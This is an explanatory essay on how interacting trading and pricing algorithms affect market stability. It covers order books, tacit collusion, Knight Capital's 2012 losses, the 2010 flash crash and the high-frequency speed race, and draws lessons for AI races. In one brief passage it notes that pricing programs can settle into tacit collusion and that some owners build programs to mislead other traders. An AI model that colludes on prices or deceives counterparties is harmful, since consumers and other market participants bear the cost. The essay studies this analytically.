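# Interacting trading algorithms as evidence on the stability of machine-mediated competition

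## Automated markets and the question of stability

Computer programs now make most of the trades on large financial exchanges and set many of the prices in retail markets. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) puts the share of automated trades at 60 to 70 per cent but gives no source for the estimate. Each program acts for an owner and pursues the goal the owner gave it. The owners are rivals, such as trading firms seeking the same profit or shops seeking the same customers. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) dates the first fast trading programs to the mid-1990s, so machines have been competing in markets for about three decades.

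Experience with automated markets interests people outside finance because states, and firms racing to build AI, may also hand parts of their rivalry to programs and have no comparable record to learn from. The market record contains examples of both instability and stability. Fast trading programs took part in sudden crashes such as that of May 2010, while some pricing programs have settled into keeping prices high together. To judge either outcome, a reader needs a few terms from finance and game theory.

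### How an order book works

An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. For an imaginary share it might hold five lines:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.04 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 600 |

Every line consists of limit orders, which are instructions to trade at a stated price or better. Each order stays in the book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $10.00. The ask is the lowest price any seller will take, here $10.02, and the spread is the two-cent difference between them. When several orders have the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest first.

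Now a pension fund sends a market order for 400 shares, which is an order to buy at once at the best price available. The exchange fills it with the 200 shares at $10.02 and another 200 at $10.03. The fund pays $4,010, or $10.025 a share, which is slightly more than the $10.02 ask just before the trade. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, warns investors that large market orders can fill at several prices. After the trade, the ask is $10.03, where 100 shares remain, and the spread is three cents. If the fund had set a limit of $10.02, it would have bought only the first 200 shares, and its order for the other 200 would have joined the book as the new bid.

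Liquidity is how much people can trade at once without moving the price much. This book has little liquidity, since an order for 1,000 shares would use up every sell offer. Liquidity can also disappear before an order arrives. If the owners of the two cheapest sell lines had cancelled just before the fund's order arrived, the fund would have paid $10.04 for every share. Traders cancel orders routinely. Bonart and Gould (2015), in *Latency and Liquidity Provision in a Limit Order Book*, counted events at the best prices of five heavily traded shares on the American exchange Nasdaq over six months. About 53 per cent were new limit orders, about 45 per cent were cancellations, and 2 or 3 per cent were market orders.

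Many of the offers in a book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. In the example, a market maker might buy at $10.00, sell at $10.02 and keep the two cents. The market maker risks losing money if the buyer at $10.02 knows that the share is about to be worth more. On older exchanges, human specialists did this work and had privileges on the trading floor in return for duties to the market. By 2010 fast trading firms had largely replaced them, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). These firms generally had neither the privileges nor the duties, so they were free to stop quoting when conditions turned bad.

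Such firms are high-frequency traders (HFTs). Their programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. American law does not define the category, as the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* notes, and in 2010 the SEC declined to adopt a single definition because one firm may run many strategies at once. Estimates of HFTs' share of American stock trading at that time varied widely but were typically half or more.

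HFTs compete on latency, the delay between an event and a program's response reaching the exchange. Suppose news suddenly makes the imaginary share worth $10.10. The market maker selling at $10.02 has to cancel before another program buys. Bonart and Gould could see these delays in their data. For a short time after a market order, nothing happens because the exchange's machines are still processing it. Then a few orders arrive from traders who cannot yet have known about the trade. Next comes a burst of activity that Bonart and Gould attribute to HFTs, who withdraw offers at the price where the trade took place and add offers on the opposite side of the book. New offers refill the gap only after that.

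### Two petrol stations

The remaining terms describe how rivals respond to one another's prices. Two neighbouring petrol stations each pay $1.00 a litre for identical petrol. Drivers buy a total of 1,000 litres a day at any price up to $1.50, and nothing above it. They go to the cheaper station and divide evenly when the prices match.

A single owner of both stations would charge $1.50, the monopoly price, and make $500 a day. Two rivals who both charged $1.50 would make $250 each, but either could drop to $1.49, take every driver and make $490. The other station then has the same incentive, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches the competitive level, within a cent or two of cost. Both stations charging that price is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. A station that raises its price sells nothing, and one that lowers it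 earns no more than before.

The stations set prices again every morning, however, so they are playing a repeated game. Each can base its price on what the other did before, for example by charging $1.50 until the other undercuts it and $1.00 from then on. Let *d* be the weight a station gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's, so that with *d* = 0.9 a dollar tomorrow counts as 90 cents now. Staying at $1.50 is worth 250 + 250*d* + 250*d*² + ..., or 250/(1 − *d*). Undercutting brings in $490 once and nothing afterwards. Staying is at least as profitable if 250/(1 − *d*) is at least 490, which requires *d* to be about 0.49 or more. If the rival took two days to notice, the undercutter would collect $490 twice and the threshold would rise to about 0.70. Quick detection therefore helps high prices last, and software can check a rival's price far more often than a manager can.

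In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) define tacit collusion as the ability of a few large sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits, at consumers' expense, without an explicit agreement. *Package deal*, a paper from the economics consultancy Oxera, reports a consensus that such coordination is stable only if firms reward rivals who keep prices up and credibly threaten those who do not. The theory allows the high price but does not predict it, because charging $1.00 every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Only evidence can settle which equilibrium real pricing programs reach.

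### Faithful programs and a faulty one

Much research on AI safety concerns a single system that fails to do what its owner wants. Markets are useful for studying harm that arises without such a failure, because trading and pricing programs mostly do what their owners want. Tsvetkova and colleagues observe that designers typically build market algorithms to benefit the owner, without regard for other traders or for the stability of the market. When such programs produce a bad result, the cause may be their interaction rather than a fault in any one of them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge, and that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. A program can also do harm by serving its owner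 as intended, since some owners want programs that mislead other traders.

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 were of a different kind. Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In late July it updated its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned on the old function. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old function once an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterward.

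When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. Staff trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old function there as well. Within about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had not acted on 97 automated emails, sent before the market opened, that pointed to the error. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reported that outside investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with another trading firm, Getco.

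Knight's errors also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. But the fault began inside Knight, and the SEC concluded that the firm could have averted the whole episode with a simple double-check of the installation. A check like that would not catch a failure of interaction, since each firm would find its own program working as designed. A count of unstable competition should therefore leave out Knight's loss, which is good evidence about software maintenance and the cost of errors at high speed but poor evidence about what happens when sound programs compete.

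### Three meanings of stability

Writers on markets use "stable" in at least three senses, and confusing them leads to bad inferences.

One is recovery after a shock. Bonart and Gould use "resilience" for the speed at which a market returns to its previous state after a large market order. In the worked example, this would be how quickly new sell offers bring the ask back to $10.02. A market may recover quickly on ordinary days and slowly on exceptional ones. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, but that studies had found that some types may worsen periods of stress.

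Stability can also mean the absence of escalating spending. Rivals who each pay to get ahead of the other may both end up poorer, with neither ahead. High-frequency traders compete on latency, and *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* calls this a "socially wasteful arms race for speed". The Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* describes some of the purchases: fibre-optic cable, then microwave towers and laser beams to save further thousandths of a second, and space for servers inside the exchange's building. The exchange measures the cords there so that no firm's is a few feet shorter than another's.

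The third sense is lasting cooperation, in which rivals maintain a restraint that benefits them all, even though each could gain right away by abandoning it. The petrol stations charging $1.50 are an example. Calling such cooperation stable does not imply approval. Drivers pay higher prices because of the stations' restraint, whereas most people would welcome the same stability between two hostile states.

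A market can have one of these and lack another. In *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*, Budish found about one speed race a minute in each stock of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. The races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The London market kept working throughout, so orderly trading doesn't show that spending on speed has stopped. Under the petrol stations' rule, cooperation may last for years, but a single price cut made by mistake ends it permanently, so the arrangement is durable but cannot recover. A milder rule, under which a price cut leads to a week at $1.00 and then a return to $1.50, would make cooperation both durable and able to recover, provided the stations cared enough about the coming week's profit.

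### The limits of the market record as an experiment

Firms introduced trading algorithms where they expected to profit, not at random. Automated markets are therefore not a natural experiment, in which outside events sort cases into groups almost as a lottery would. The markets were also changing in other ways. For instance, the specialists' duties disappeared along with the specialists. If the new market behaves differently from the old one, the cause may be the algorithms, the loss of those duties, or something else that changed in the same years. There is no human-only market in the same shares for comparison.

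A count of crashes among trading programs is little use for comparing them with human traders until someone estimates how often humans would have crashed the same market. High prices need the same comparison, since human sellers can collude too. Comparing periods with different amounts of automation helps only a little. The SEC noted in 2010 that American stock markets had kept operating smoothly through the autumn of 2008, at record volumes, unlike in some earlier financial crises. This is some evidence in favour of automation, but the crises also differed in many other ways. The lack of a baseline is at least as serious a problem when the competitors are states. Human governments have started wars and arms races without any software, and instability in automated markets is an argument against delegating decisions to software only if people in the same position would have done better.

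Laboratory experiments come closer, because the experimenter decides which players are human. In the studies that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, algorithmic traders could make markets more efficient, possibly at the expense of the human traders, and in small markets self-taught pricing programs were often more collusive than people. The games are much simpler than a real exchange, but they do allow humans and machines to be compared. The review also reports that people trade more rationally when algorithms are present, and that price bubbles shrink, so the human traders in today's markets are not a reliable control group. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore call for controlled experiments that directly compare human-only, machine-only and mixed groups.

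## How a flash crash unfolds

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices that no news explains and that largely reverses within minutes. In the best-documented case, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered to close 348 points down. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, reconstructed the events in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited version of the report's summary. The investigators described no malfunction like the one at Knight Capital, and the largest seller's program followed its instructions throughout.

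### The fall in the futures market

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A buyer gains $50 for every point the price rises and loses $50 for every point it falls, and the reverse is true for a seller. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because they profit on the contracts when the market falls. In May 2010, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares.

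Investors were already nervous about the Greek government's debts. By 2:30 pm in New York, the buy offers in the E-mini's order book had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect shares it held. Each minute, its program aimed to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the minute before. It took no account of price and had no schedule.

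The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs based on price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The difference suggests that the method of selling mattered a great deal, although traders were also unusually nervous on 6 May.

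HFTs were probably among the first buyers, along with long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The HFTs built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. As a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon began to sell. From 2:41 to 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the fund for the remaining buyers, and the price fell by about 3 per cent. Trading volume also rose, which made the fund's program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the joint report, attributes the crash to a loop in which this faster selling raised volume further.

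By 2:45, high volume no longer meant that a seller could find buyers easily, as it usually does. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, HFTs traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were buying from one another and reselling almost at once, which the investigators called a "hot-potato" effect. The fund's program counted these trades as ordinary volume. Under its 9 per cent rule, every 10,000 contracts that HFTs traded among themselves in one minute could lead it to sell another 900 in the next.

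*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), a draft paper based on the exchange's record of every trade, traced the price to the second. In the few seconds before 2:45:28, the price dropped another 1.7 per cent. Buy offers in the order book had by then fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.

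| New York time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 | Sustained selling meets few buyers |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The price reaches its low and trading pauses |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

The fund's program kept selling after the low. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising. Other investors also kept selling. Kirilenko and colleagues defined "fundamental" sellers and buyers as accounts that ended the day with a large position on one side. In the 13 minutes of the fall, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. In the 23 minutes of the recovery, the sellers sold over 110,000 more,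 at a somewhat slower rate, and the buyers bought a similar number. Heavy selling continued, so the price recovered mainly because buyers came back.

### How the fall spread to shares

Arbitrage ties the E-mini to the shares in the index. SPY is a fund that holds those shares and trades like a share, so its price and the E-mini's should move together. If selling pushes the E-mini down to 1,090 while SPY still trades at the equivalent of 1,092, an arbitrageur who buys the future and sells the fund gains two points when the prices meet again, whichever way the market moves. This trade supports the E-mini but pushes SPY down. On 6 May, both fell by about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44. The connection also exists on other days. *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, a study of the same two markets, finds a positive but short-lived relationship between their order flows,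 with most influence on prices when markets are volatile.

A separate breakdown began in individual shares at about 2:45, when the E-mini was close to its low. Many market makers' programs were built to stop if prices moved too far, leaving staff to decide whether to continue. They did not know whether their price data were wrong, or whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with unbalanced positions. Because so many prices were falling at once, some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms widened their spreads, others offered fewer shares, and a significant number left the market. Firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead, which added sell orders where buyers were already scarce.

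Each firm had good reason to stop trading. A market maker who keeps buying during an unexplained fall may lose heavily, and one firm leaving does little harm. But when many left at once, the only quotes left for some market orders were stub quotes, which market makers post at absurd prices to meet a duty to quote both a buying and a selling price. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Still, over 98 per cent of the shares traded were priced within 10 per cent of their 2:40 level.

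### The feedback loop as a formula

A simple model shows how a moderate sale can produce a large fall. Let λ be the price fall caused by the sale of one contract, so that a sale of *Q* contracts lowers the price by λ*Q*. Let *k* be the number of further contracts that traders sell for each point of fall. Some of these further sales come from stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell if the price drops to a stated level. On 6 May, many small investors' stop-loss orders added to the selling of individual shares.

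The first sale lowers the price by λ*Q*. That fall sets off *k* × λ*Q* further sales, which lower the price by another λ*k* × λ*Q*, and so on:

total fall = λ*Q* + λ*Q*(λ*k*) + λ*Q*(λ*k*)² + ... = λ*Q*/(1 − λ*k*)

A one-point fall in price triggers selling that lowers the price by a further λ*k* points. The product λ*k* is the feedback factor. Suppose λ is 0.1 point per 1,000 contracts. A first sale of 10,000 contracts would then lower the price by one point on its own.

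| *k* (contracts sold per point of fall) | Feedback factor λ*k* | Total fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 9,500 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1 | no limit |

With *k* = 5,000, the successive falls are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. With *k* = 10,000, each fall is as large as the one before, so the price in the model keeps falling. A real fall ends when new buyers arrive, when the triggered sellers have nothing left to sell, or when the exchange stops trading. Small changes in *k* matter most when each fall is nearly as large as the one before. Raising *k* from 9,000 to 9,500 doubles the total fall caused by the same initial sale.

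λ can change too, because a sale moves the price further when the order book is thin. With *k* fixed at 5,000, a doubling of λ to 0.2 point per 1,000 contracts raises the feedback factor from 0.5 to 1. A two-point fall then becomes a runaway one, even though no trader's selling rule has changed. The disappearance of more than 99 per cent of the E-mini's buy offers on 6 May was therefore dangerous in itself, whatever rules the sellers were following.

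The fund's program reacted to volume, not price, but the same arithmetic applies to a feedback loop through volume. Suppose other traders' ordinary business comes to *V* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute, including the program's own sale. Each extra contract the program sells in one minute then leads it to sell 0.09*m* more in the next, and its selling rate settles at 0.09*V*/(1 − 0.09*m*). That rate is about 10 per cent of ordinary volume when *m* = 1, 16 per cent when *m* = 5 and 90 per cent when *m* = 10. When *m* is 12 or more, the rate grows without limit. Hot-potato trading raises *m*, and on 6 May it did so when buyers willing to hold the contracts were scarcest.

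*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) uses about 400,000 trades in American shares to estimate how far a sale of a given size should move the price, depending on the market's activity and volatility. By this method, the fund's sale should have lowered the E-mini by 0.61 per cent. The actual fall was 5.12 per cent, more than eight times as much. If feedback explained the whole gap, the feedback factor would have been about 0.88.

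The factor of 0.88 is only a rough guide. It may overstate the feedback, because other investors were selling too and the prediction uses trading conditions from the previous month, when the order book was fuller. But a more conventional method that Kyle and Obizhaeva reject predicts a fall of only 0.03 per cent, which would imply a factor above 0.99. They suspect that the speed of the sale was decisive. Their model implies that sales of this size should occur several times a year, and they conjecture that most cause no crash because the sellers take longer.

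### The dispute over causes

CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the crash had no single culprit. The American government later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had contributed to it by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. Much of the research since then has been about why the market could not absorb the fund's sale.

HFTs were the early suspects. In a 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that HFTs had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, because they resold what they had bought and competed with the fund for buyers. In the abstract of the finished article, published in 2017, they instead emphasized that HFTs did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

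The article's evidence comes from 16 high-frequency traders (HFTs), accounts that traded very often but kept their holdings small. For each second of 3, 4 and 5 May, the researchers compared the change in these accounts' holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before it, then tested whether the relationship changed during the fall on 6 May. They found almost no difference for the HFTs, but the relationship did change for slower market makers, who on ordinary days tended to buy while the price was falling and sell while it was rising. Even so, those market makers did not dump their holdings before the trading pause, while the HFTs sold about 2,000 contracts during the final stages of the fall.

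The two conclusions are compatible, and the draft contained both. HFTs could follow the same rule on 5 May and 6 May and still do more harm on the second day. A limit of a few thousand contracts causes little trouble when buying and selling roughly balance, because an HFT can soon pass its holding on. When 75,000 contracts arrive in 20 minutes, the same limit turns HFTs from buyers into sellers while the selling is still under way. In the formula, a constant *k* likewise produces a larger fall when λ rises. Evidence of unchanged behaviour therefore counts against the idea that HFTs panicked, but it does not show that their programs were harmless.

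The size of the HFTs' contribution is harder to establish. Their net sales of 2,000 contracts were small beside the 35,000 that the fund sold during the fall, and according to the draft, they could have neither caused nor prevented the fall without dramatically changing their strategies. They may have done more damage by generating trading volume that sped up the fund's program. The data also cover only completed trades, not withdrawn orders, so they cannot show whose buy offers were withdrawn from the order book. The 2017 article therefore describes how holdings and prices moved together without claiming which caused which.

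In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) look instead at the links between markets. Arbitrage normally gives a large seller access to buyers in other markets. An arbitrageur buys the E-mini from the fund and sells SPY to someone who has never traded futures, so the fund indirectly reaches SPY's buyers. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) explains that a seller whose market loses this connection reaches only local buyers. λ then jumps because one order book has to absorb the whole sale.

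Just before the plunge, prices for the same thing drifted apart, both between the E-mini and SPY and between different exchanges' quotes for the 31 shares that crashed most heavily. According to Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, in INSEAD Knowledge, the shares that first showed such gaps were the first to crash. At the widest point, the cheapest E-mini on offer cost over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, so anyone able to trade in both markets at those prices could have made an immediate profit. The fund sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which it did not get back when the market recovered.

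This theory seems to conflict with the joint report, in which arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares. Both can be right if arbitrage worked for the first several minutes and failed near the end, and the investigators did suggest that by 2:45 arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough. A weakness of the theory is that the price gaps could be an effect of the crash, because quotes in different places fall out of step when prices move very fast, even if arbitrageurs are trying to keep up. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". A study summarised in CFA Institute's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* gives the theory some support, as it found that the splitting of trade among many venues helped to explain extreme price movements.

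Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) trace the crash to one-sided order flow earlier in the day. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and takes the difference between buying and selling in each, counting a trade as buying if the buyer appears to have initiated it. A block of 1,000 contracts with 700 sales and 300 purchases has an imbalance of 400, or 40 per cent, and VPIN averages this over many blocks. A high average is a warning that market makers are accumulating a position on one side, possibly from traders who know more than they do, and so have reason to withdraw. Kirilenko and colleagues note that VPIN reached abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed its value as a warning in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), finding that it peaked after the crash and that its predictive power came mostly from a mechanical link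 with trading intensity.

A case from 1987 weakens any explanation that relies on fast programs alone. Three days after that year's stock market crash, a large seller, whom the press identified as George Soros, sold S&P 500 futures when trading opened. The price fell by 22 per cent and recovered within minutes. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that a sale of that size should have lowered the price by about 6 per cent. People made those trades on an exchange floor, so a rapid sale could overwhelm a market long before HFTs replaced human market makers. One episode cannot show whether such events were as common then as they are now.

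### The Treasury market in 2014 and European shares in 2022

Two later events had very different triggers. Between 9:33 and 9:45 am on 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back. The yield on ten-year Treasury notes, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then returned to about where it had been. In a joint report in 2015, staff from five American agencies identified no single cause. They found no order comparable to the fund's 75,000 contracts, and the day's weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier. They did find that the order book was thin. Fast trading firms had cut the quantities they offered, and banks that deal in Treasuries had widened their spreads.

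On 2 May 2022, a typing error by a Citigroup trader in London turned an intended $58 million share sale into an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators who fined the bank in 2024, its controls blocked part of the order, and a program sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Sweden's main share index fell by about 8 per cent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. As at Knight Capital, the trigger was a mistake inside one firm, so the relevant evidence is how other traders responded. The regulators' case concerned Citigroup's controls and did not measure that response. The market was probably thinner than usual because of a public holiday in Britain, so some of the fall may reflect a high λ with little feedback.

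The trigger and the amplification need different remedies. A price limit on the fund's program might have prevented the crash of 2010, and a better check on order size would have stopped Citigroup's sale. Neither measure would have helped in 2014, since investigators could not find an order that triggered the event.

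## The race for trading speed and what it says about AI races

Investors bear much of the expense of the arms race for trading speed, even on days without a crash. People also use "arms race" for the rivalry between companies, and between governments, to build more capable AI first. The trading race is much easier to study, because researchers have measured the prize, the winning margins and the number of serious competitors.

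### Why every firm buys speed

Latency arbitrage means profiting from an out-of-date price before the trader who posted it can change it. When public news makes a share worth $10.10, a market maker still offering 200 shares at $10.02 tries to cancel while rival programs try to buy. A program that buys all 200 gains 8 cents a share, or $16. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the outcome depends on whose message arrives first. Traders call a successful purchase of this kind sniping.

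Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market for this race. In older theories of trading, a market maker loses money to people who know something it does not. In their account, everyone learns the news at the same time, and somebody still profits because the exchange has to process one message before the others. Even a market maker with the best equipment will usually lose this race. If ten equally fast firms see the news and one of them has posted the outdated offer, the other nine all try to accept it, and the firm that posted it cancels in time only one time in ten.

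A small example shows why firms pay for speed. Two firms compete for outdated offers worth $10 million a year, and a faster connection costs $3 million a year. If the firms are equally fast, they split the $10 million. Otherwise, the faster firm takes all of it. Each cell gives firm A's yearly profit and then firm B's, in millions of dollars.

| | B does not buy speed | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
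| A does not buy speed | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A buys speed | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 million more by buying. The same is true for B, so both buy and make $2 million each, when they could have made $5 million each if both had stayed slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves them all worse off. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on trading, also describes the speed race this way. New firms also join as long as a share of the prize covers the cost. A third firm would make a small profit here, and a fourth would lose money. In the model of Budish, Cramton and Shim, firms end up spending the entire prize on speed.

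The money that traders race for comes from investors. A market maker that loses $500 a day to snipers and trades 100,000 shares a day with ordinary investors has to charge those investors an extra half cent a share to break even. It also has reason to offer fewer shares, because a sniper takes all of an outdated offer, however large, while few ordinary investors want to trade large amounts. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in their 2013 draft that spreads are wider than they need to be, but they do not argue that spreads are wider than they were before electronic trading.

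### Shorter windows, the same profit

Competition normally reduces easy profits. Budish, Cramton and Shim tested whether it had done so here by tracking price gaps between the E-mini, which trades in Chicago, and SPY, which trades in New York, from 2005 to 2011. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout, or $4 per E-mini contract. The number of gaps rose and fell with market volatility. It averaged about a thousand a day, and the gaps were worth around $75 million a year in total.

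Firms spent heavily in those years to reach the same small profits sooner. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. By 2013 microwave links had cut it to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete. The draft describes the prize as a "constant" of the market's design, because each security trades in its own order book and nothing in the design makes the two prices move at the same instant. Over intervals of one millisecond, the correlation between the two securities' price changes in 2011 was below 0.01.

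The constant profit found for one pair of American securities over seven years does not hold in every speed race. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measures arbitrage in which a trader makes several linked trades in quick succession on the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Kraken. On Binance, the delay between the first two trades was mostly 70 to 80 milliseconds at first and later under 10, and profits per sequence also fell. The paper's hypothesis is that competition increased.

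### What the losers' messages reveal

The $75 million estimate covers a single type of trade. Extending it to a whole market is hard because ordinary market data record only events that change the order book. If a program tries to buy an outdated offer too late, or a market maker tries to cancel one too late, the book doesn't change and the data omit the attempt. The exchange does send whoever was too late a message that the attempt failed.

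Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, were the first to use these messages to count races. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get them from the London Stock Exchange. The roughly 2.2 billion messages covered every share in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network recorded when each message arrived, before the exchange's own machines could affect the sequence.

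The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book, and at least one message succeeded and at least one failed. The messages could all be attempts to trade, or some could be attempts to cancel. They also had to arrive at the "same time", which is a matter of judgement because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant.

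By this definition, the average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day. The usual winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). This was so small that in about 4 per cent of races, small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order, and the message that arrived slightly later won. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, or 44 per cent under a looser definition that allowed up to 3 milliseconds.

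The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races were unprofitable one second later. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of wins and 87 per cent of losses. They did about 80 per cent of the buying and selling against outdated offers but had posted about 42 per cent of those offers, so on balance they gained money at everyone else's expense.

For investors, the races worked like a tax of about 0.5 basis points (0.005 per cent) on trades outside the races, or about 50 pence on £10,000 of shares. The total cost of trading, measured by the spread, was about 3 basis points, so eliminating latency arbitrage would have cut that cost by about 17 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Different definitions of a race give global totals from $2.3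 billion to $8.4 billion. The evidence for the British total is much firmer than for the global one, which assumes that other exchanges resemble London.

Newer studies use less revealing data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders arriving within microseconds of one another at CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades. Races are its leading explanation, but CME's public data leave out failed attempts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) has the same problem and warns that competition is more extensive than public data show. It finds the gaps between events cluster around 29 microseconds, about the time a signal takes to travel from the exchange to a trader's machine and back. The fastest programs need only a few microseconds to decide.

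A dispute at Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, suggests that some firms now compete over nanoseconds (billionths of a second). According to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, the French firm Mosaic Finance accused rivals of sending the start of a message before they had any reason to trade, so that they could complete it as an order faster when news arrived. Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested that this saved up to 6.4 nanoseconds, which quadrupled the chance of being first. Eurex disputed the accusation, and a court rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds. Eurex then announced that its limits on messages would also cover such fragments from April 2026, but denied that it was prohibiting the technique.

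Eurex had already found that firms had an incentive to send messages purely to hold a place in the queue. Its *Insights into trading system dynamics* explains that the first few bytes of a message reserve its place. In July 2020 Eurex gave firms an address for messages they turned out not to want, and its network discards anything sent there. This reduced the load on the trading system but did not change the reward for being first.

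### Batch auctions and the exchanges' interests

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose reducing the reward for speed by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and fills them at a single price. A firm that is faster than its rivals by δ benefits only when news arrives so late in the interval that the firm can respond before the close and its rivals cannot. For an interval of length τ, this happens a fraction δ/τ of the time. A one-millisecond advantage is therefore worth a thousandth of its value in continuous trading if auctions run every second, and a hundredth if they run ten times a second.

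Batching also makes firms compete on price. If the market maker's offer at $10.02 is still there when the auction closes, several rivals who know the share is worth $10.10 have to outbid one another to buy it. Their bids raise the auction price to about $10.10, so the market maker sells at a fair price.

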